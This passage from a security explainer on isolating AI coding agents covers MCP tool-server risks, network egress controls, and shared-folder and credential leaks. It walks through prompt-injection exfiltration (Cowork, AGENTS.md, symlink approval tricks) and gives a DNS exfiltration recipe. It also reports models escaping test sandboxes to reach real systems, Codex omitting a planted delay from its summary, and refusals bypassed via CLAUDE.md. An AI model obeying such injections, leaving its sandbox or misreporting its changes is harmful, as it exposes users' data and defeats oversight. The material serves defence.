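Companies that evaluated Cowork asked Anthropic about this, and Anthropic's current answer is to let administrators collect event logs afterwards. A log can help reconstruct an attack, but it doesn't replace software that could recognise and stop one in progress. Docker Sandboxes has a similar drawback, since its microVMs hide their processes from the host by design.

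Moving tool servers to the host makes them visible again to the host's security software, which partly supports Anthropic's point about auditing. But monitoring a server doesn't limit what it can do, and a malicious server that reads files and contacts a web service may look much like a legitimate one. Per-command sandboxes and ordinary Linux containers avoid most of this trade-off between isolation and visibility because their processes run on the host's kernel, where security software can usually monitor them.

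### A configuration entry is a command

Every product that starts local servers on the host has the same problem, because it runs whatever command the configuration entry contains. Cantina, a security company, quotes code from MCP's official TypeScript kit that passes the command and its arguments directly to the function that creates a new process.

The kit doesn't send the command through a shell, so an attacker can't simply add a second command after `&&`. But an entry can name a shell as its program, and then the shell runs anything in the arguments.

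The program doesn't have to be a tool server either, because the client can check only by starting it and waiting for a valid MCP reply. If the program deletes a folder instead, the client reports a failed connection after the folder is gone. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this behaviour as the root of a vulnerability affecting much of the MCP ecosystem.

### Is this a flaw in MCP?

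In 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the official kits make it too easy for developers to let untrusted input choose a command. The company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories of tool servers, nine of which accepted it. They also listed flaws in ten products, three of which had patches at the time.

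flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports the criticism, gives 73 million downloads for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. OX's figure is probably the sum of these, 152 million. Download totals don't measure how many systems are vulnerable, and installing FastMCP normally downloads the official kit as well. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, and the figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

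OX asked Anthropic either to require developers to specify permitted commands in advance or to add a setting with an explicit warning that arbitrary commands were allowed. Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. In a statement reported in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic said the behaviour wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user must approve the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and make developers responsible for securing their own code.

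Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes much the same position. Starting a local server already lets it run code, so the kit doesn't try to protect the client's machine from a malicious one. The policy states that the connection to a local server "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer rights has to isolate it themselves.

Anthropic's position is strongest when a person installs a tool server on their own computer, because they have asked to run a program. A list of approved program names wouldn't help much. A list that included `npx` would allow any package in the npm registry, even a malicious one. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands, but OX got around the restriction in its own test by using an `npx` option that runs other commands.

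User approval is a much weaker defence on a shared web service. Letta AI's interface let customers connect only to remote servers, but its back end still accepted local ones. OX used this to run commands on Letta's production machines without approval from anyone at Letta. Letta's developers should have made the back end reject the request, but OX reasonably argues that a clear warning in the kit would make such mistakes less common.

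The code editor Windsurf is a harder case for Anthropic's argument about approval. OX reports that an attacker's website could lead Windsurf's agent to add a server to the configuration file without showing the user the change. Windsurf then ran the new entry immediately, so the user never agreed to run the command. OX describes this as needing no user interaction, although its account begins with the user visiting the site and copying a prompt from it.

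To strengthen consent, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers proposed requiring applications with one-click installation to show the full command and ask for approval first, as Visual Studio Code and Cursor already did. The protocol's security guide now requires this and forbids applications from cutting off long commands. The maintainers also recommend highlighting dangerous patterns such as `sudo` or access to SSH keys.

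This would reveal a configuration entry that openly sends a key to an outside website, but not malicious code inside a package, because the command `npx weather-server` looks the same whether or not the package is malicious. Sandboxing the new process would limit the damage in both cases, and both OX and MCP's maintainers recommend it.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A consent prompt also fails if the program acts before displaying it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review proposed changes, and its settings file contains an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before asking whether to trust the folder.

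The command sandbox wouldn't have contained this attack, because hooks run outside it. A container or virtual machine around all of Claude Code would have limited the hook to whatever that environment could reach.

In all three cases, Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code process the project's settings only after the user had accepted the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat input from opening a project, loading its configuration or listening for local connections as if it came from the internet.

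A user who trusts a hostile project will still run its hooks, only slightly later. Unless an organisation has made the sandbox mandatory, project settings can also weaken Claude Code's sandbox, for example by listing commands to run outside it. These commands still go through the usual permission checks. Claude Code refuses some changes from a project, including any attempt to turn off the sandbox's file restrictions completely.

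### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. The default settings of current products fall short of this list in some places.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Current products |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good places | Required | Claude Code's sandbox and Codex restrict commands' connections |
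| Block writes outside the project | Required | Both do this for commands, apart from temporary folders |
| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Required | Both protect important configuration files from commands |
| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | Not Claude Code's default |
| Sandbox the whole editor, including hooks, skills and tool servers | Recommended | Requires a wider boundary than the command sandbox |
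| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Docker Sandboxes and Cowork do this for the agent's code |
| Ask every time an action needs an exception | Recommended | Claude Code can remember an approved host |
| Inject secrets without giving them to the agent | Recommended | Docker Sandboxes does this for API keys |
| Clear out old code and secrets | Recommended | claude.ai's files last for one session |

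NVIDIA wants only the user to edit configuration files, by hand and with no option to approve a change that the agent proposes, because these files can start programs outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing the files that define its hooks and tool servers, but its own file-editing tools run outside the sandbox, so permission rules have to protect these files from them. Codex makes the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders in a project read-only.

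NVIDIA also wants the agent to ask again each time it needs a connection that the user has approved before, although remembering approvals is a common way to reduce prompts. Claude Code instead keeps an approved host open for the rest of the session, or permanently if the user chooses. NVIDIA's rule gives an attacker fewer chances to reuse an old approval, but it would bring back many of the prompts that people stop reading. A short, carefully chosen allowlist is probably a better compromise for services that a project uses every day.

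NVIDIA's split between required and recommended controls reflects the attack that concerns it most, in which hostile text takes over an otherwise trustworthy agent. Limits on the agent's commands help a great deal against that attack, but they don't stop a malicious tool server that the host application has started outside the sandbox, because the server can read files and contact an attacker without using those commands. Confining tool servers should also be a requirement for anyone who installs unfamiliar ones.

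## What can confined code still do with network access?

A container with an open network gives little protection against theft, because code inside it can send out anything it can read. A malicious version of Ana's document server couldn't open her SSH key from inside the container, but Docker's default `bridge` network would let it upload every project document she had given it. An attacker could also use the connection to send the server new commands while it runs.

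Agent systems often leave outgoing network access open. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined two systems, and both let agents run any code with outgoing connections and unrestricted file access. There is also little research on egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper under network egress control.

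An operator can cut the connection, limit it to certain addresses, limit it to certain domain names, or inspect each request. Suppose a malicious weather server is allowed to contact one weather service and tries to send out a stolen password. The table shows how each control would handle five ways of sending it.

| Where the password goes | No network | Address rules | Domain allowlist | Request inspection |
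|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own server | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An attacker's site at the same address as the weather service | Blocked | Gets through | Usually blocked | Blocked |
| A name lookup | Blocked, if the setting covers lookups | Often gets through | Blocked, if the proxy handles all lookups | Blocked, if the proxy handles all lookups |
| The attacker's account on the approved service | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through | Blocked, if a rule checks the account |
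| The approved service, if the attacker runs it | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through | Usually gets through |

### No network, except for name lookups

Docker's `none` mode gives a container only its own private `localhost`, so code inside has no route to any other machine. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs code for AI agents, has a weaker "Sandbox" mode that Amazon originally advertised as complete isolation. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in this mode could still look up domain names.

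Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as `example.com` into a numerical address. An attacker who owns `evil.example` and runs its name server can use lookups to receive stolen data:

1. The confined code encodes some of the data as letters and asks for the address of `mzxw6ytb.evil.example`.
2. The resolver, the machine that handles lookups for the sandbox, doesn't have the answer, so it asks the attacker's name server.
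3. The attacker decodes the data from the name and can put a command in the reply.

Code in the sandbox could send data out in the domain names it looked up, without connecting directly to the attacker's machine. A name can hold about 250 characters, so a 400-byte SSH key would need only three or four lookups. BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could also use this channel to type commands into the sandbox and see the results. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Amazon has since closed the channel, according to BeyondTrust's update of April 2026.

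NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers. This stops code from contacting the attacker's name server directly, but an ordinary trusted resolver would still forward the question in step 2. To close the channel, the resolver must also refuse unapproved names.

### Address rules

A firewall can limit a container to approved IP addresses, as AgentBox's does. These rules cover all kinds of traffic, even if the program ignores its proxy settings. But an attacker's site may share an approved address, and an approved service may move to an address the firewall blocks.

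*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that operators had to keep updating their rules as services moved between addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, considers address rules insufficient for outside services because their addresses change, and calls for rules based on domain names.

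Address rules are more useful for protecting nearby machines. A sandbox that can't reach the internet may still reach the user's home or office network, including a router's settings page, a shared disk or a test database with no password.

On a rented cloud machine, the most useful address confined code can reach is often 169.254.169.254, the provider's metadata service, which gives programs temporary keys to the customer's cloud account. With those keys, the code can call the provider's control plane, the interface for managing storage, databases and secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the default role in an AgentCore starter kit could include full access to a database service and to stored secrets, and read access to every storage bucket in the account. Blocking the metadata address helps, but the role should also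 have fewer permissions in case the code gets its keys another way.

### Domain allowlists

A proxy can check domain names instead of IP addresses, as Claude Code's does, and then relay the encrypted data without reading it. According to Anthropic, that proxy looks up a name only after it has passed the allowlist, so the DNS trick doesn't work with unapproved names.

This check relies on the name the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program requests an approved site through the proxy, then names a different site on the same hosting network inside the encrypted request. The proxy can't read the second name. Docker describes this weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying, but a proxy that decrypts traffic can detect the mismatch. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy to users who need stronger guarantees.

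An attacker who controls an approved domain name can also point it at a machine on the user's own network. Claude Code's proxy blocks names that lead only to the user's own computer or the cloud metadata address, but it allows private addresses, such as those beginning with 10. The stricter proxy in *Permission Denied* checks the address behind each approved name and also blocks private ranges.

An allowlist is least effective when anyone can open an account on an approved site. Anthropic and Docker warn that code can use a broad domain such as `github.com` to send data out. The operations agents in *Caging the Agents* may contact `hooks.slack.com`, where the workplace chat service Slack receives messages from other programs. Other organisations' Slack workspaces receive messages at the same domain, so confined code could post stolen data to a workspace the attacker owns, even though the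 paper states that its rules keep agents away from arbitrary addresses of this kind.

### How files left Cowork

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor published an attack of this kind. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that blocked nearly all outside domains. It allowed `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the steps:

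1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a document found online. It looks like a skill, but it contains hidden instructions in tiny white text.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, and the model reads the hidden instructions.
4. The model follows them and runs a command that uploads the largest available file to Anthropic's file service. The command uses an API key from the document, which belongs to the attacker.
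5. The proxy finds `api.anthropic.com` on its allowlist and lets the upload through.
6. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Cowork didn't ask the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack also worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described the same route out of Claude's code interpreter, and PromptArmor reports that Anthropic acknowledged that finding without fixing it. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork's allowlist was meant to help protect users from this type of theft.

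Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. The proxy checked the file's destination domain but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain approves every function that code can reach through it. Approving Anthropic's API so that Cowork could use the model had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

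Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to decrypt requests to its API. Each virtual machine has its own session token, and the proxy accepts only requests that carry it, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't make the same check on its servers because Cowork requests look the same there as requests from any other program that uses the API.

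The new proxy may not withstand an attacker who gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive this, because the other four run inside the virtual machine, as the proxy does. The fix also covers only Anthropic's API. If an administrator approves a cloud-storage domain, confined code may be able to upload files to an attacker's account there.

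A domain allowlist would also have let the malicious Postmark tool server copy emails to its author, because the server sent the copies through the email service it legitimately used.

### Inspecting each request

To inspect encrypted requests, an operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. Programs then accept an encrypted connection that ends at the proxy. The proxy reads the request, applies its rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination.

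*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models through reinforcement learning, describes a proxy whose rules can match a request's host, path and method, such as GET for reading or POST for sending. In some environments, agents can download AI models but not datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing both. A rule that checked only the domain couldn't allow one and block the other.

Allowing only GET requests doesn't prevent theft, because a program can put stolen data in the web address it requests. Rules about paths and methods also don't show who owns an account, so the proxy has to check the key or token in the request, as Cowork's now does. Services identify accounts in different ways, so somebody has to write and maintain rules for each service.

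A proxy can also decrypt traffic without checking it for stolen data. Claude Code has an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt requests to add secrets the confined code never holds, but Anthropic says this setting doesn't filter the content of the requests.

### When the user pastes in the attack

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee could be tricked into starting an attack. The researcher sent an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine setup steps but also told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, a file of cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of Anthropic's 25 repeat runs.

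This result comes from one carefully written prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes can fail in a case like this because the user supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack. A network rule could have blocked the upload regardless of the reason for it, and a file restriction could have prevented access to the keys.

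Claude Code's command sandbox might not have been enough with its default settings, which leave credential files readable and let the user approve new hosts. An employee who trusts the prompt may well approve one. A stricter setting blocks unlisted hosts without prompting the user. NVIDIA similarly recommends company-wide blocklists that individual users can't override.

Each limit can also stop attacks that the other misses. If the attacker had asked for the keys to be sent to an account on an approved site, a domain allowlist would have let them through, but a file limit would still have protected them.

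### Test environments that were not offline

Network limits work only if they are in force. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in total. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

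The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed the open connection until the review in July. The six runs don't show how many environments had an open connection, because a model may not have used it in every one. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company's wider search of recent internal tests found more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block all connections except the one to the model's API by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It has also set its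 own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar incident had occurred. A spokesperson for Irregular, quoted in Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but it included a cache for downloading software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), its models found a previously unknown flaw in the cache software and used it to get out of the environment. A simple test for open connections would not have revealed the flaw. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since changed its network so that an attacker who takes over one workload can't open internet access from that workload alone.

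Network settings can also fail in everyday operations. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that creates sandboxes for training coding agents at Amazon. In a live check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because the label had no effect unless a modified version of the software also installed the firewall rules. The service now refuses to apply the label without installing the rules.

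*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors examine how AI companies constrain their internal agents, including whether the companies follow their own policies consistently.

### What an operator can test

*Permission Denied* ran three kinds of test before each agent started. Some confirmed that the sandbox blocked forbidden actions, some tried to get around the limits, and some confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required test failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox. A similar set of tests for a containerised weather server might look like this:

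| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open an unapproved website by name | Refused |
| Open it by numerical address, then on an unusual port | Refused |
| Repeat these attempts from a child process | Refused |
| Look up an unapproved name | No answer |
| Contact the cloud metadata address, the router and another local machine | Refused |
| Upload a harmless file to an approved service with another account's key | Refused, if the rules check accounts |
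| Fetch today's weather | Works |

The tests need to run in the same environment as the confined code. In Claude Code, a command that the user types at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask the agent to run the test instead. Operators should also repeat the tests whenever the configuration changes. Sandman checks outgoing network access and other settings in each sandbox before using it to grade an agent's work.

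Incoming connections also need testing. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes, even though the sandboxes' limits on outgoing traffic worked. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox.

### What strict rules cost

All 12 coding agents in *Permission Denied* performed worse under its strictest profile. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

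But these figures combine network, file and privilege limits, and the network rules were probably not the main cause of the drop in success. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights. Adding the network rules, the file limits and further privilege limits reduced it only to 65.1%.

The network allowlist contained 205 domains that developers commonly use. The official solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks needed downloads from a total of 30 domains, 21 of which weren't on the list. But the network rules alone made only one task impossible, because approved sites had equivalent software or data. Agents often wasted effort before finding another route, and trials that ran into the network limits averaged 10.5 blocked connections.

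If each entry grants access to every function behind a domain, a list this long grants access to a great many functions. *Permission Denied* measured how the rules affected the agents' work but didn't test whether the rules would stop a theft.

Two features of the proxy in *Avalon-M1* should make strict rules easier to use. It gives a reason with each refusal, so tools fail immediately instead of hanging. It can also run in an audit mode that records what it would have blocked, so an operator can see what access legitimate tasks need before enforcing the rules.

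Package installation is fairly easy to accommodate because it mostly happens during setup. *Avalon-M1* allows setup to run under a looser policy, then switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened during setup. As with AgentBox's installation step, adding private files only after the switch is safer.

Most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved host. Anthropic's workaround is to run the command outside the sandbox, which also removes the sandbox's file limits.

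Blocking the network can also change test results without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues checked 500 reference fixes for software bugs, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

Web search is the hardest case, because nobody can list in advance every site that a useful search might return. Existing products and designs handle it in several ways:

- In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can list the extra hosts that a command needs. A second model reviews the list, and the approved hosts stay open only for that command.
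- Since May 2026, Cowork's administrators have been able to limit which hosts the agent may fetch when it processes search results, PromptArmor reports.
- *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sends internet traffic from sandboxes through an inspecting proxy and requires approval.

All three still allow some leaks, because code can put stolen data in the address of a page it requests from an attacker's site. It is safer to give the web-search server no private files and the file-reading server no network access. Neither server's code can then steal files over the network by itself, although the model can still pass text from one to the other.

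## What can confined code still do with files and credentials?

Cutting off the network stops confined code from sending files straight to an attacker, but the code can still use everything the user has shared with it. It can read any file in a shared folder. If it can also write there, it can leave code that a program outside the sandbox will later run. If it can use a credential, such as a key or password, it can misuse the associated account even if it never sees the credential itself.

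### What a shared folder contains

Users share a folder with a sandbox because it holds the files they are working on, such as source code, contracts or customer records. These files are often what an attacker wants, so the sandbox can protect the rest of the computer perfectly and still expose the most valuable data.

Project folders also tend to hold keys, often in a `.env` file that developers exclude from version control to avoid publishing it by accident. That exclusion does not hide the file from code in a sandbox. Docker warns that even in Docker Sandboxes' clone mode, the agent can read `.env` and every other excluded file in the original project.

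Agents' own settings files can contain keys too. The security company Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found 428 that accidentally included a Claude Code settings file, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. About one in 13 of those files contained working keys for npm, GitHub or Hugging Face. One likely cause is that Claude Code saves commands the user has permanently approved, and a command can contain a key.

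A read-only mount doesn't stop confined code from reading the files and credentials in a shared folder. It is safer to share a narrower folder (`project/docs` instead of `project`) and to keep keys outside it.

Sharing a folder can also expose files outside it. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and Docker Sandboxes checks access by path. If a file in a writable project folder is a hard link to a file elsewhere on the computer, the agent can read and change that file. Confined code can't create a link to a file it can't see, so the link must already exist. Package managers such as pnpm can create these links to share one copy of a package between projects. A change made in one sandbox could then affect every project that shares that copy.

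### Files that something else runs later

Suppose Ana runs an agent in a microVM that can write to her project folder, and a malicious package inside the microVM adds a command to the project's test script. When she later runs `npm test` in her own terminal, the command runs on her laptop with all her permissions, even though the microVM worked correctly.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven security findings in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe. The researchers, from Pillar Security, therefore include in an agent's blast radius everything it can write that the host later trusts.

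| What confined code changes | What sets it off outside |
|---|---|
| Build files, such as `Makefile` or `package.json` | The user builds, tests or installs the project |
| Git hooks (scripts attached to version-control actions) | The user commits or pushes a change |
| Git settings that name a helper program | Git, an editor or another agent inspects the project |
| Instructions for an automated build server | The user pushes the project to that server |
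| Editor tasks and language interpreters | The user opens the project in an editor |
| Agent settings | The user starts an agent in the folder |
| Agent instructions and memory | An agent reads them at the start of a session |

Some attacks need almost no action from the user. Cursor's Python extension runs outside the sandbox and looks for copies of Python in each project. In one attack, the agent replaced the project's copy, and the extension ran the replacement just to identify it.

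Similarly, Git settings can name a program for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. The security company Manifold Security found that several agents could trigger such a program just by inspecting a project. Codex and three other agents were still vulnerable when the company published its findings, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. An outside attacker has to deliver the project as a ready-made folder, such as a zip file, because cloning a project doesn't copy these settings. Confined code that can write to the project's `.git` folder can change the settings directly.

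Attackers already use editor tasks to run malicious code. Google Cloud describes a task file that a human analyst confirmed was malicious and that Google links to a known threat actor. Opening the folder that contains the file in an editor such as Visual Studio Code leads to code being fetched from GitHub and run in memory.

Cursor's developers fixed the findings specific to their editor, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex. Google classed the two findings that affected it as hard to exploit and left them unpatched, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google is right that the user must first trust a project containing hostile text, but people who download other developers' code do that routinely, and a malicious extension inside the sandbox can write the file itself without fooling the model.

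### Settings that start a new tool server

An agent's settings are an especially useful target because a new entry can start a tool server outside the sandbox. The security company Adversa AI tested this with hostile projects in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that all four started tool servers listed in the project's own files after the user accepted a single prompt that defaulted to "yes". Only Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Claude Code's prompt used to include an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off, but Anthropic removed it.

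Confined code may face fewer obstacles than a stranger's project, since the user has probably already trusted the folder. An automated build server may not show a trust prompt, because nobody is there to answer it. Adversa AI showed that an outsider's proposed change could start a tool server on such a machine and send out the machine's environment variables. These machines often hold signing certificates and deployment keys.

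### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security described an attack that led an agent to add the attacker's tool server to its own settings. The attack used `AGENTS.md`, a text file of developers' instructions for coding agents. Forever's software had stopped a customer's agent from installing a malicious package called `function-color`, and its researchers traced the instruction to install it to an `AGENTS.md` in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there. A website can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything, and operating systems don't warn about plain text files as they do about downloaded programs.

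Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the researchers reproduced the attack by opening Codex in a folder with the malicious file and giving it an arbitrary task. Codex first changed its settings and installed the package, then started the task. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the new settings entry was a server called "project tools". Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session started the attacker's server, whichever folder the user opened.

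The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file was 13 KB long and read like dull engineering guidelines. Its length and style seem to have mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

Claude Code was harder to attack, and the researchers wrote a different file for it, which presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. The attack worked about half the time, and the researchers could then use the token to take over the user's account.

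The published rates omit the number of attempts, and Forever sells software that monitors agents. It is also unclear how Codex's sandbox was configured. Under its default limits, changing settings in the home folder should have required an exception. Forever does advise users to keep sandboxes and approval prompts on.

People often run agents in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers had done so, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

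A malicious tool server could write the same kind of file with only write access to one shared folder. If the agent followed the instructions in it and changed its settings, the attacker would have a second tool server, this time outside the container. Running the whole agent in a container would keep the changed settings inside it, unless the user had mounted the settings folder from the host.

### When the damage leaves as ordinary work

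NVIDIA's red team wrote a malicious library that planted an instruction file from inside a sandbox. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Codex worked on a small program that used the library, with internet access off. The library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and created an `AGENTS.md`. Codex followed the file, added a five-minute delay to the program, and left the delay out of its summary of the changes.

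OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of any compromised library. That is fair inside the sandbox, where the library could already run code. But the library's code would have stayed there, while the altered program left the sandbox presented as the agent's own work, with a misleading summary for whoever had to approve it.

### Memory that outlasts the session

A planted instruction can also remain in place after the user removes the extension that wrote it. Anthropic lists several things that agents reload at each start, including saved memories, `CLAUDE.md` files (Claude Code's equivalent of `AGENTS.md`), shared folders and the working files of scheduled agents. An injection in any of them takes effect again each time the agent starts.

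Instructions saved in a file can keep affecting an agent in later sessions, as a case in Check Point's report shows, although the attacker there was the agent's own user. Claude refused requests from someone breaking into nine Mexican government agencies, so they put instructions for security testing in a `CLAUDE.md` file. Later sessions adopted the instructions automatically, and the agent ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

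Deleting a sandbox clears only the memory stored inside it. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works in the cloud while its user is away, keeps what it learned from a connected app after the user disconnects the app, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. If that memory includes a planted instruction, the user also has to reset the memory.

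### Choosing how to share a folder

Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Docker Sandboxes can mount the project folder directly, use a private clone of it, or run without it.

| Mount | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Access to the user's project | Whatever the user copies in or out |
| Read-only | Any change to the folder | Reading everything in it, including keys |
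| Private clone | Changes to the original | Reading the original, and anything harmful that the user merges |
| Read-write, no deletion | Removing files | Reading, and planting new files |
| Read-write | Nothing within the folder | Reading, changing, deleting and planting files |

The no-deletion mode is useful against a careless agent but gives little protection against a malicious one, because code that can still overwrite a file can destroy its contents without deleting anything.

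Deleting a disposable workspace removes most of what an attacker leaves behind. Docker deletes everything in the microVM when the user removes the sandbox, but keeps the files when the user stops and restarts it. Even a sandbox with no project folder may share a store of skills with the host. If confined code can change a skill there, the change could remain after the sandbox is removed.

### Links that lead out of the folder

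A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and programs normally follow it automatically. Inside a container, a link to `~/.ssh` leads only to the container's own files. The link is dangerous when a program outside the sandbox follows it, or when a tool server runs without a container and checks paths itself.

Suppose a file server may open only files in `/home/ana/project`, and somebody requests `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`. The path passes the check, but if `notes.txt` is a link to Ana's SSH key, the operating system opens the key. To prevent this, the server has to find the file's real location and check that. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-67366* describes a file server that checked the path before finding the real location.

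Cymulate found a link flaw in Anthropic's own file server too in 2025, along with a simpler mistake. The server checked only whether a path began with the approved folder's name, so approval for `/home/ana/project` would also have covered `/home/ana/project-private`. A researcher reporting a similar link flaw in another server on Openwall (2026) found that Anthropic's server now checks each file's real location, as do two others. Even after a correct check, an attacker could swap the file for a link before the server opens it. A narrow mount is safer because it doesn't depend on the server's code.

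A sandboxed command in Claude Code could create a link that pointed outside the project. Claude Code's file-editing tool, which runs outside the sandbox, then followed the link and wrote there without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) explains that neither the command nor the tool could have done this alone. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64.

### Why approval and review miss things

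Links can also make an approval prompt misleading. Wiz's *GhostApproval* tested six coding assistants with a project in which `project_settings.json` was a link to a sensitive file, such as the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer. Claude Code's reasoning identified the link's target as a settings file for the user's terminal, but its approval prompt named only `project_settings.json` as the file to edit. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before it showed the accept and reject buttons.

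Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but a user can't meaningfully consent to an edit when the prompt names the wrong file. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report, yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

Adversa AI's *SymJack* uses the same trick to install a tool server. The developer approves copying a video into a documentation folder, but the copy is written to the agent's settings and registers the attacker's server. The server starts outside the sandbox at the next restart.

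Blocking every change to settings files, as NVIDIA recommends, would stop this if the block applies to their real location and covers the right files. Cursor protected `.git` folders by path, but Git can keep the same data in a folder with another name. Cursor also ran hooks from a `.claude` folder, so a product that protects only its own settings can still let an agent write settings that another product uses.

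Docker advises users to treat files from a sandbox like a contribution from a stranger and review them before use. The usual review command, `git diff`, doesn't show Git hooks because they sit inside the `.git` folder, so users have to check that folder separately.

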